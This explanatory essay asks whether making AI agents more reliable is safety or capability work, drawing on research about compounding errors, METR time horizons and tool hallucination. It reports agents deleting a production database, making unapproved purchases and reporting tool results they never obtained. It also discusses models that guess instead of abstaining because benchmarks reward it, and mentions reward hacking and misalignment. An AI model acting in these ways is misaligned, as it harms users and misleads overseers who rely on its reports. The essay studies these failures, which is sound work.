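# Whether making AI agents more reliable counts as safety work or capability work

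## What agent reliability is and why its label is disputed

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, such as opening files, searching the web, changing database records or sending messages. Agent reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, and how limited the damage is when it fails. Research on reliability makes agents less harmful, and also easier to sell and to leave unsupervised. People who work on AI therefore disagree about whether to call it safety work, meaning research meant to reduce harm from AI systems, or capability work, meaning research that makes AI systems do more or cost less.

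### How an agent works

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference in Singapore, defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". The lack of oversight matters most here, because a person can notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but when an agent sends a wrong instruction to a payment system, the money moves before anyone can catch the error.

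An AI agent works in a loop, which Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) label "sense, think, act" in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. In an airline's customer-service agent, for example, the model receives the customer's request, the airline's rules and a list of tools, such as one that looks up a booking and one that issues a refund. The model cannot access the booking system directly, so it produces structured text that names a tool and fills in details such as the booking number. An ordinary program around the model, which developers call a scaffold, reads that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses everything in its input to produce the next tool call, and the loop ends when it produces a final reply instead.

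An agent can fail in this loop even when every output looks plausible. It may choose the wrong tool, rely on stale memory, skip a check, retry endlessly or pass a case to a human too late. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, and no single component appears to have failed. So reliability is a property of the whole system, including the model, tools, permissions and people, and a better model does not guarantee it.

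### Reliability and the success rate

Developers usually report one number for an agent, the share of benchmark tasks it completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows what that number leaves out by comparing two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. The first succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 on every run, while the second has a 60% chance of succeeding at any task on each run. Testing will reveal which tasks the first agent fails, so its owner can keep it away from them, as long as new tasks resemble the tested ones. The second agent has no safe subset of tasks. If it receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, it may approve it three times and refuse it twice.

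Outcome consistency measures this difference. If an agent attempts each task several times and *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. For the steady agent, *p* is always 1 or 0, and both give a score of 1. For the erratic agent, which succeeds three times in five on every task, *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.2², or 0.04. In five attempts at one task, the erratic agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and a chance of just under 8% of succeeding all five times. A developer who counts the best of five attempts will therefore rank it far above the steady agent, while a customer who needs the right result every time will rank it far below.

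Consistency alone does not make an agent trustworthy, because an agent that fails every task on every run also scores a perfect 1 by the same formula. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure consistency alongside robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and the severity of the damage.

Reliability engineers also count some events differently from benchmark designers. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person, although this would count as a failure in a plain completion rate.

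An agent that succeeds at everything is trivially consistent, so capability and reliability meet at the limit. Rabanser and colleagues concede this to critics who think that enough capability will make reliability research redundant, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy to do high-stakes work autonomously. They base that range on judgement rather than experiment, but reliability is a separate subject only if the threshold is about that high. If raising the success rate to, say, 95% also fixed the other reliability problems, reliability research would just be a kind of capability research.

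### Accidents as a safety topic since 2016

When machine-learning researchers first drew up an experimental programme for AI safety, they focused on accidents. Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. *Concrete Problems* defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other implementation errors. It treated reducing accident risk as what public discussion often called "AI safety".

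The paper named five problems:

- avoiding negative side effects
- avoiding reward hacking, where a system scores well through a loophole in its objective
- scalable oversight, or supervising systems whose every action people cannot check
- safe exploration, or trying out new actions without disaster
- robustness to distributional change, or coping with conditions unlike those in training

This notion of accident covers more than slips by an otherwise well-behaved agent. A system that hacks its reward may be highly competent, but its behavior is still an accident in the 2016 sense because the designer wanted something else.

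Over the following years, researchers diverged on what AI safety covered. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) described it as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human competence, but still listed reliability and error tolerance among its research topics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues expanded the scope of safety to include monitoring and the wider system around an AI. Some researchers kept to the original subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real-world cases. Others concentrated on catastrophe. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) weighed the danger of AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend (misalignment) against the danger of people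 misusing AGI that follows instructions.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, departs most sharply from the 2016 classification. It sorts harms by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake the AI causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many parties, with no single one at fault. Reward hacking, which was classed as an accident in 2016, now falls under misalignment. The paper discusses mistakes for two pages and then leaves them out of its plan.

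Shah and colleagues argue that mistakes need no special research effort from people worried about the worst outcomes, a fairly careful version of the view that reducing accidents is ordinary engineering. They say that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so a major part of the remedy is to make systems more capable, which many people are already doing. They add that testing and other standard engineering practices work well when there is no adversary. They think a mistake could still be disastrous in military use or in the invention of harmful technologies. Their plan concerns only harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and they call the remedy for mistakes "safety engineering", so it would be unfair to read them as denying that an agent that wrecks a company's records is unsafe.

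Not everyone in the field holds this view. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence, groups reliability failures with loss of control under the heading "risks from malfunctions", according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Two uses of the words, and what hangs on them

Few people dispute the basic definitions of safety work and capability work, but one project can meet both, and the two sides treat such projects differently.

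Those who count reliability research as safety work do so because it prevents harm. Song and colleagues describe safe AI as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure" and include reliable systems in one of their three main research areas. They limit safety research to work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". By this wording, a project that makes a system more powerful can still qualify if it also makes the system more trustworthy. Capability work is then everything else, such as faster chips, cheaper training, or higher scores with no gain in trustworthiness.

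Their opponents classify research by whether the problem would be solved anyway. They count it as safety work only if it addresses harms that neither greater capability nor commercial pressure will fix. On this view, a project that every agent company has reason to fund is capability work, even if the researchers care only about preventing harm.

The usage a researcher adopts affects what they work on. Researchers who want to lower the risks from AI and follow Shah and colleagues will study oversight of misaligned models and leave agent errors to product teams, while those who follow Song and colleagues will count agent errors among their priorities.

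The label can also affect how research money is spent. Song and colleagues call for faster investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with commercially driven growth in capability. The organisers of the follow-up meeting, which produced Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), aimed to attract both private and public funds to the field. If reliability counts as safety, some of those funds can go to work that an agent company would have paid for itself. Philanthropists and agent developers have already backed the same measurements in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, though one project proves little about funders in general. Two philanthropic funders, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, supported the study along with several Princeton programmes, and OpenAI and Google contributed computing credits.

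The label also affects what companies can claim about their work. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the view that safety research depends on progress in capabilities and on access to the most advanced models, and cites a 2023 statement by the AI company Anthropic as an example. Critics call this view an excuse to build ever more capable AI for profit and status, and they use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. Reliability is hard for them to classify because a lower error rate can both help sell an agent and actually reduce harm. Independent researchers also describe weak reliability as both a safety problem and an economic one. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a Princeton submission on the security of agents, lists it among the threats that gains in capability have not reduced.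 Rabanser and colleagues, also at Princeton, offer it as a possible reason why agents have changed the economy so slowly.

### The two arguments

The case for calling reliability research safety work starts with the harm agents have already done. Rabanser and colleagues recount that agents have deleted a production database and made a purchase the user had not approved, and such losses are no smaller for being unintended. Agents also give people less chance to catch a failure than chatbots do. *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a summary by the German AI research centre DFKI, reports experts' concern that unreliability can become a major problem because people have less control over what agents do. The problem also seems unlikely to solve itself if reliability has improved as little as the Princeton measurements indicate while capability rose. In older industries, the label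 was settled long ago. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and everyone calls that safety even though it also helps airlines sell tickets. On this argument, research that stops agents from harming people is safety work, even if someone profits from it.

One argument for calling reliability research capability work is that unreliability limits how companies can use agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people can get good use from an assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten, but could not accept the same failures from an agent that works autonomously. Without that unpredictability, companies can remove the human reviewer, give the agent more valuable work and run many more copies of it. They have little need for encouragement from safety funders, because unreliability was the concern about AI that respondents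 raised most often in an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people, and the company that fixes it first stands to win customers. The research also doesn't change the agent's goals, and an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong ones. Even advocates of reliability research say it speeds up development. Rabanser and colleagues call systematic reliability evaluation "a basis for accelerating model development, not a distraction from it".

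## How small errors compound over long tasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on a single step can still fail most of its long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent's chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If its error rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, it will finish about 90% of the time.

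The same formula gives the longest task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) write this length as ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *s* is the success rate, *p* is the accuracy on each step and ln is the natural logarithm. For a success rate of one half, the 99% agent can manage about 69 steps and the 99.9% agent about 693. They use the formula to argue that progress in AI can look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely shows on a benchmark of short questions, but it doubles the length of task the agent can finish. They offer this as a reason why further spending on larger models might pay off, so they treat a lower error rate as a source of economic value.

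### What users do with the gain

Cutting an agent's error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step makes it safer on the tasks it already has. On a 69-step task, the expected number of mistakes falls from 0.69 to 0.069, assuming the agent continues after a mistake. But the better agent can also finish tasks ten times as long at the old success rate, and users may well give it those tasks. On a 693-step task, it makes about 0.69 mistakes on average, as many as the worse agent made on 69-step tasks.

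The same is true for stricter users. If they always assign the longest task that the agent can finish with probability *s*, the expected number of mistakes per task is about −ln(*s*), whatever the error rate per step. That comes to 0.69 for users who accept success half the time, 0.22 for those who require 80% and 0.01 for those who require 99%. On these assumptions, the expected number of mistakes per task depends only on the success rate users require, and reliability research only makes the tasks longer, which supports the view that it is capability work.

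Counting mistakes per unit of work changes the comparison. Suppose a company has 693,000 steps of work each month. The 99% agent would do it as about 10,000 short tasks and make about 6,900 mistakes, while the 99.9% agent would do it as 1,000 long tasks and make about 690. Half the tasks fail with either agent, so half the work is spoiled. The better agent does a tenth of the harm if each mistake does its own damage, like a payment to the wrong account, but it is no improvement if the only harm is wasted work. The tenfold gain also disappears if the company responds by giving its agents ten times as much work.

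### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that an agent's accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that it never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption on a task so simple that bad planning or missing knowledge could not explain a failure. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

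Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

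Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This could be because the model's input was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own wrong answers. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length explains part of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they inserted more. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

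Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but their earlier errors still made later ones more likely. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but less accurate when some were wrong. Training models to write out their reasoning before answering, known as "thinking", did help. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

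Thinking also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would imply about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini, or per-step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.81%. Few short benchmarks could detect that difference, even though GPT-5 handled 18 times as many words as Gemini.

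Developers introduced thinking to make models better at reasoning, so mainstream capability research may have largely solved the reliability problem of self-conditioning, at least on this task. It is less clear how far this result applies to real agents. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated on three agent benchmarks, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They admit that deciding which steps were correct is a matter of judgement.

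### Time horizons and the half-life model

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates with new results, provides a larger body of data from real software work. It rates agents by the length of the tasks they can do. METR pays human experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and runs agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours.

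Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding model to METR's data, using minutes of human work in place of steps. In his version, an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

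Under this model, every agent's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon should be about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Given the noise, Ord considered this close enough to 0.32 to think the model roughly right.

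Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, fitted much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures as an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. When METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, the 50% horizon rose to 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

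### How much of the gap comes from curve fitting

METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off a single S-shaped logistic curve, fitted to an agent's results on tasks of all lengths. The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on how steep the curve is. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average steepness at roughly 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The odds of failure are one to one at the 50% horizon and one to four at the 80% horizon. At that steepness, task length must be halved about 2.3 times to cut the odds of failure fourfold, so an average agent's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. A large gap between the two horizons is common, though Opus 4.5's was extreme.

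Failures on very easy tasks can make the curve too flat. METR (2026) explains in a post on its modelling choices that the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so the fitting method penalises the curve heavily when an agent fails one. This produces a shallower slope, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it had measured at the time, by changing all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

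Errors in estimated task lengths also flatten the curve, as did a coding mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. The published figures for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks predate that correction. For Opus 4.6, METR's corrected curve puts the 80% horizon at about a tenth of the 50% horizon. When METR also adjusted for noise in task lengths, using several kinds of curve, the ratio was between 0.17 and 0.23. METR stresses that this adjustment is very uncertain, but none of these ratios reaches 0.32. The fitting method seems to explain only part of the gap.

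Differences between tasks could explain much of the rest. If the compounding model held exactly, an agent working at its 50% horizon would succeed on about half its attempts at each task. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the others. Under the consistency formula of Rabanser and colleagues, its score is at least 0.67, while the compounding model predicts 0. Agents fail at many long tasks because the tasks contain something they cannot do, and making fewer random slips would not help with those.

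### From a constant failure rate to a falling one

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant, as in Ord's model, if the parameter κ is 1, and falls over time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that his constant rate was probably wrong.

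The falling failure rate may reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks rather than agents settling into a task and recovering from their early mistakes. Ord pointed out in his first paper that such a mixture would produce the same curve even if the failure rate were constant within each task, because the hard tasks would fail early and leave mostly easy ones. The same caution applies to the human results, which METR pooled across people of different ability. Human success was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would have left 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours).

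The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated horizon at the success rates that high-stakes work needs. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6 implies under 40 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

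The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 fell in this range, where a slight change in success rates can move the estimate a long way, so I would not rely much on a ratio of 0.09.

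The compounding model is therefore best used as a baseline for comparing agents. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) list whether any general theory can predict reliability over such tasks as an open problem. They also decline to treat the growth of METR's horizons as a law, because nobody has settled whether it carries over to messier work. Ramez Naam, a technology commentator, thinks it does not. He reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The strongest agents have also become too capable for the tests to measure well, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title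 of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

In Hamilton's fits, stronger models have a lower failure rate throughout the task, so ordinary capability progress has already been reducing compounding. But κ, which describes how the failure rate changes during a task, shows no clear link to model size. Hamilton suggests training agents to bring their failure rate down as a task proceeds, as humans seem to do. This might be a reliability goal that capability progress has neglected, but it would not suit every user. Ord notes that if two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower κ does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones, which is a drawback for people who want an agent they can trust with short, routine jobs.

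Waiting for capability gains to solve the problem could also take years. With a constant failure rate and horizons that double every seven months, Ord calculates that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. Horizons have grown faster since 2023, doubling about every 131 days on METR's newer tasks, which would shorten the wait to a little over two years. The wait would be longer if the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

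### Ways to reduce compounding

Developers can train models on long tasks, but if they reward only the final result, the reward reveals little about which of several hundred steps went wrong. Chen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly score the intermediate steps instead. They warn that if developers train and test agents on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, the training and the tests can be wrong in the same way. Training can have large effects, though. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four additions in one turn without written reasoning, while R1, its thinking version, managed over 100. This kind of training raises task success directly because developers reward success.

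Asking a model to check its own work has helped less. Sinha and colleagues told models to re-verify the running total on every turn. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their input and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly. Chen and colleagues report that, in the wider literature, self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning unless the model can compare its work with something outside itself.

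External checks work better than stronger reasoning alone. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, reports results on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel itineraries with many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models did so about 10% of the time. When researchers added separate programs to check the plans, the best system reached about 65%.

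An agent with 99% accuracy per step that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes performs like one with 99.9% accuracy, and can finish tasks ten times as long. Much of this ability comes from the scaffold, which can retry a failed call or restore an earlier state. Chen and colleagues find that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. Repair only helps where the agent can undo the mistake. It can rewrite a faulty line of code, but it may not be able to recall an email or recover a deleted database.

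Developers can also control what stays in the model's input. When Sinha and colleagues limited models' input to the most recent turns, the models stayed accurate for longer because they saw fewer of their old errors. This worked because the running total contained everything the model needed from earlier turns. In other tasks, an agent that forgets its early turns may forget an instruction that still applies. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a method called Context-Folding, which is meant to avoid this by letting the agent work on a subtask separately and keep only a short summary of it.

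When they work, all of these methods raise task success, because anything that raises *p* also raises *p*ⁿ, except for a check that makes the agent stop and hand the task to a person. Pan and colleagues count that handoff as a success. The table compares the two uses of a check for an agent with 99% accuracy on a 100-step task. It assumes that the check catches nine in ten mistakes and never raises a false alarm.

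| What happens when the check finds a mistake | Finished correctly | Finished with a mistake | Handed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 36.6% | 63.4% | 0% |
| The agent repairs it and continues | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0% |
| The agent stops | 36.6% | 3.9% | 59.5% |

Stopping leaves the fewest faulty results but doesn't increase the number of tasks the agent completes. Repair is much more valuable to a customer, but its safety benefit depends on users keeping tasks the same length. If they give the repairing agent 1,000 steps instead of 100, it finishes with a mistake 63% of the time, as often as the agent with no check did on 100-step tasks. The stopping agent would return more than 99.9% of 1,000-step tasks unfinished, so users would have little reason to assign them.

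## Hallucinated actions and accidental damage

The compounding formula gives every mistake the same weight, but a mistake that wastes an hour of work matters less than one that sends a customer's money to a stranger. The harm depends on how often an agent acts wrongly and on what it can change. A hallucinated action is one based on something the agent made up. Accidental damage is loss that an agent causes while trying to do its legitimate task. Either can happen without the other. A call to a nonexistent tool usually fails without causing damage, while an agent can get every detail right and still delete a file its user wanted to keep.

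### What agents make up

The airline agent described earlier would be inventing a tool if it tried to call a hotel-cancellation tool that it doesn't have, and inventing an argument if it called the refund tool with an extra field that the tool doesn't accept. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a simple check for both errors. Before any call runs, a program compares it with a registry of the tools that exist and the inputs each one accepts. According to the paper, permission systems don't perform this check because they only control what an agent may do with real tools.

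An invented value is harder to catch than an invented tool or field. If a customer asks for a refund without giving a booking number, the agent may fill in a number of the right length. The tool and the field both exist, so the call passes the registry check, and the refund may go to someone else. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) puts made-up values in the same class as made-up fields, although a registry check catches only the fields. In NoisyToolBench, a test described by Albayaydh and colleagues, users left out details that a tool required, and the models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking.

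An agent can also assume a fact without inventing any inputs to its tool calls. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told agents to confirm that a policy file was the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing from it. The file's metadata gave the year as 2024, but the official registry gave 2025. An agent that wrote the briefing anyway had assumed which record was right.

Agents also report results they never obtained. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes agents that state values their tools did not return. Its experiments use the same harmless prompt throughout and change only the tool's response, so a leading question cannot explain the fabrication.

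The scaffold can cause false reports too. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives fabrication rates for 13 models, ranging from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, counting only runs that it classes as semantically wrong. In 469 of these runs by proprietary models, no tool ran. In 462 of those, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response. The scaffold accepted the final answer and ended the task before running the tool, so the user received the model's prediction of the result. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs with this scaffold and in 93.5% with a different interface. A developer could prevent many of these false reports by making the model stop writing after each tool call, without retraining it.

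### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out someone's birthday from patterns because birthdays don't follow any.

The proof links errors in writing to errors in judging. A model gives every sentence a probability, so anyone can use it to test sentences by counting a sentence as valid when its probability is above a threshold. If this test can't separate true birthdays from false ones, the model will also write false ones, and its error rate in writing will be at least roughly twice the test's error rate. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model straight after this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays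 wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and scores only if its patch passes the tests. On such a test, an agent that stops to ask what the user meant scores zero, the same as an agent that breaks the program.

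In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. But o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick it even though it makes up more answers.

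The argument shows that developers have an incentive to produce models that guess, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. Most of its evidence is also about answering questions, not taking actions. Albayaydh and colleagues report that the tendency to make up missing tool inputs has been attributed to training on next-word prediction. That attribution fits the first half of the explanation better than the second.

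OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, argues that no model will ever reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer. It also argues that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain. On this account, developers need to make models more willing to abstain as well as more knowledgeable.

### A scoring rule that makes abstaining pay

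Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

At a threshold of *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should abstain. At 95% it averages 0.5 points and should answer, and at 90% it breaks even. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and a threshold of 0 is ordinary grading. Kalai and colleagues want to add the rule to established benchmarks because separate hallucination tests have little influence on which models look best.

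In the 2026 paper, they tested whether the rule would make a simple safeguard worth adopting. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the scores of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, although its errors fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. When they stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard raised every model's score at each penalty they tried. When they used ordinary grading and explicitly told the model to guess, it picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly.

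Even when told the rule, the models were not good at judging what they knew. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to actions. If a right action gains *g* and a wrong one loses *d*, and asking a person costs nothing, an agent should act only when its confidence is above *d*/(*g* + *d*). Suppose a correct refund saves an airline $5 of staff time and a mistaken one costs it $495. The agent should be 99% sure before it pays. If the airline can recover all but $20 of a mistaken payment, 80% is enough. Kalai and colleagues say that a penalty should ideally reflect real harm but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application. A company that runs an agent can better estimate what a wrong refund costs.

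### When stronger reasoning makes it worse

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters made things up more when they were better at reasoning. The researchers took 296 tools and wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with the right one. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant tool in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was always to admit that it could not help. A second language model judged whether it had instead made up a tool or a result, or misused the irrelevant tool.

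The researchers then trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on tool-use problems with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting and another did not. They also tried two ways to reduce hallucinations in the reasoning version. The table gives the hallucination rates in both tests and the reward on ordinary tool-use problems (a higher reward is better).

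| Version of the model | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

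The reasoning version performed its task much better but was much worse at reporting that it lacked a tool. Its score on a separate tool-calling benchmark also rose, from 13.6 to 23.5. Even training on school mathematics, which involved no tools, made the model hallucinate tools more often.

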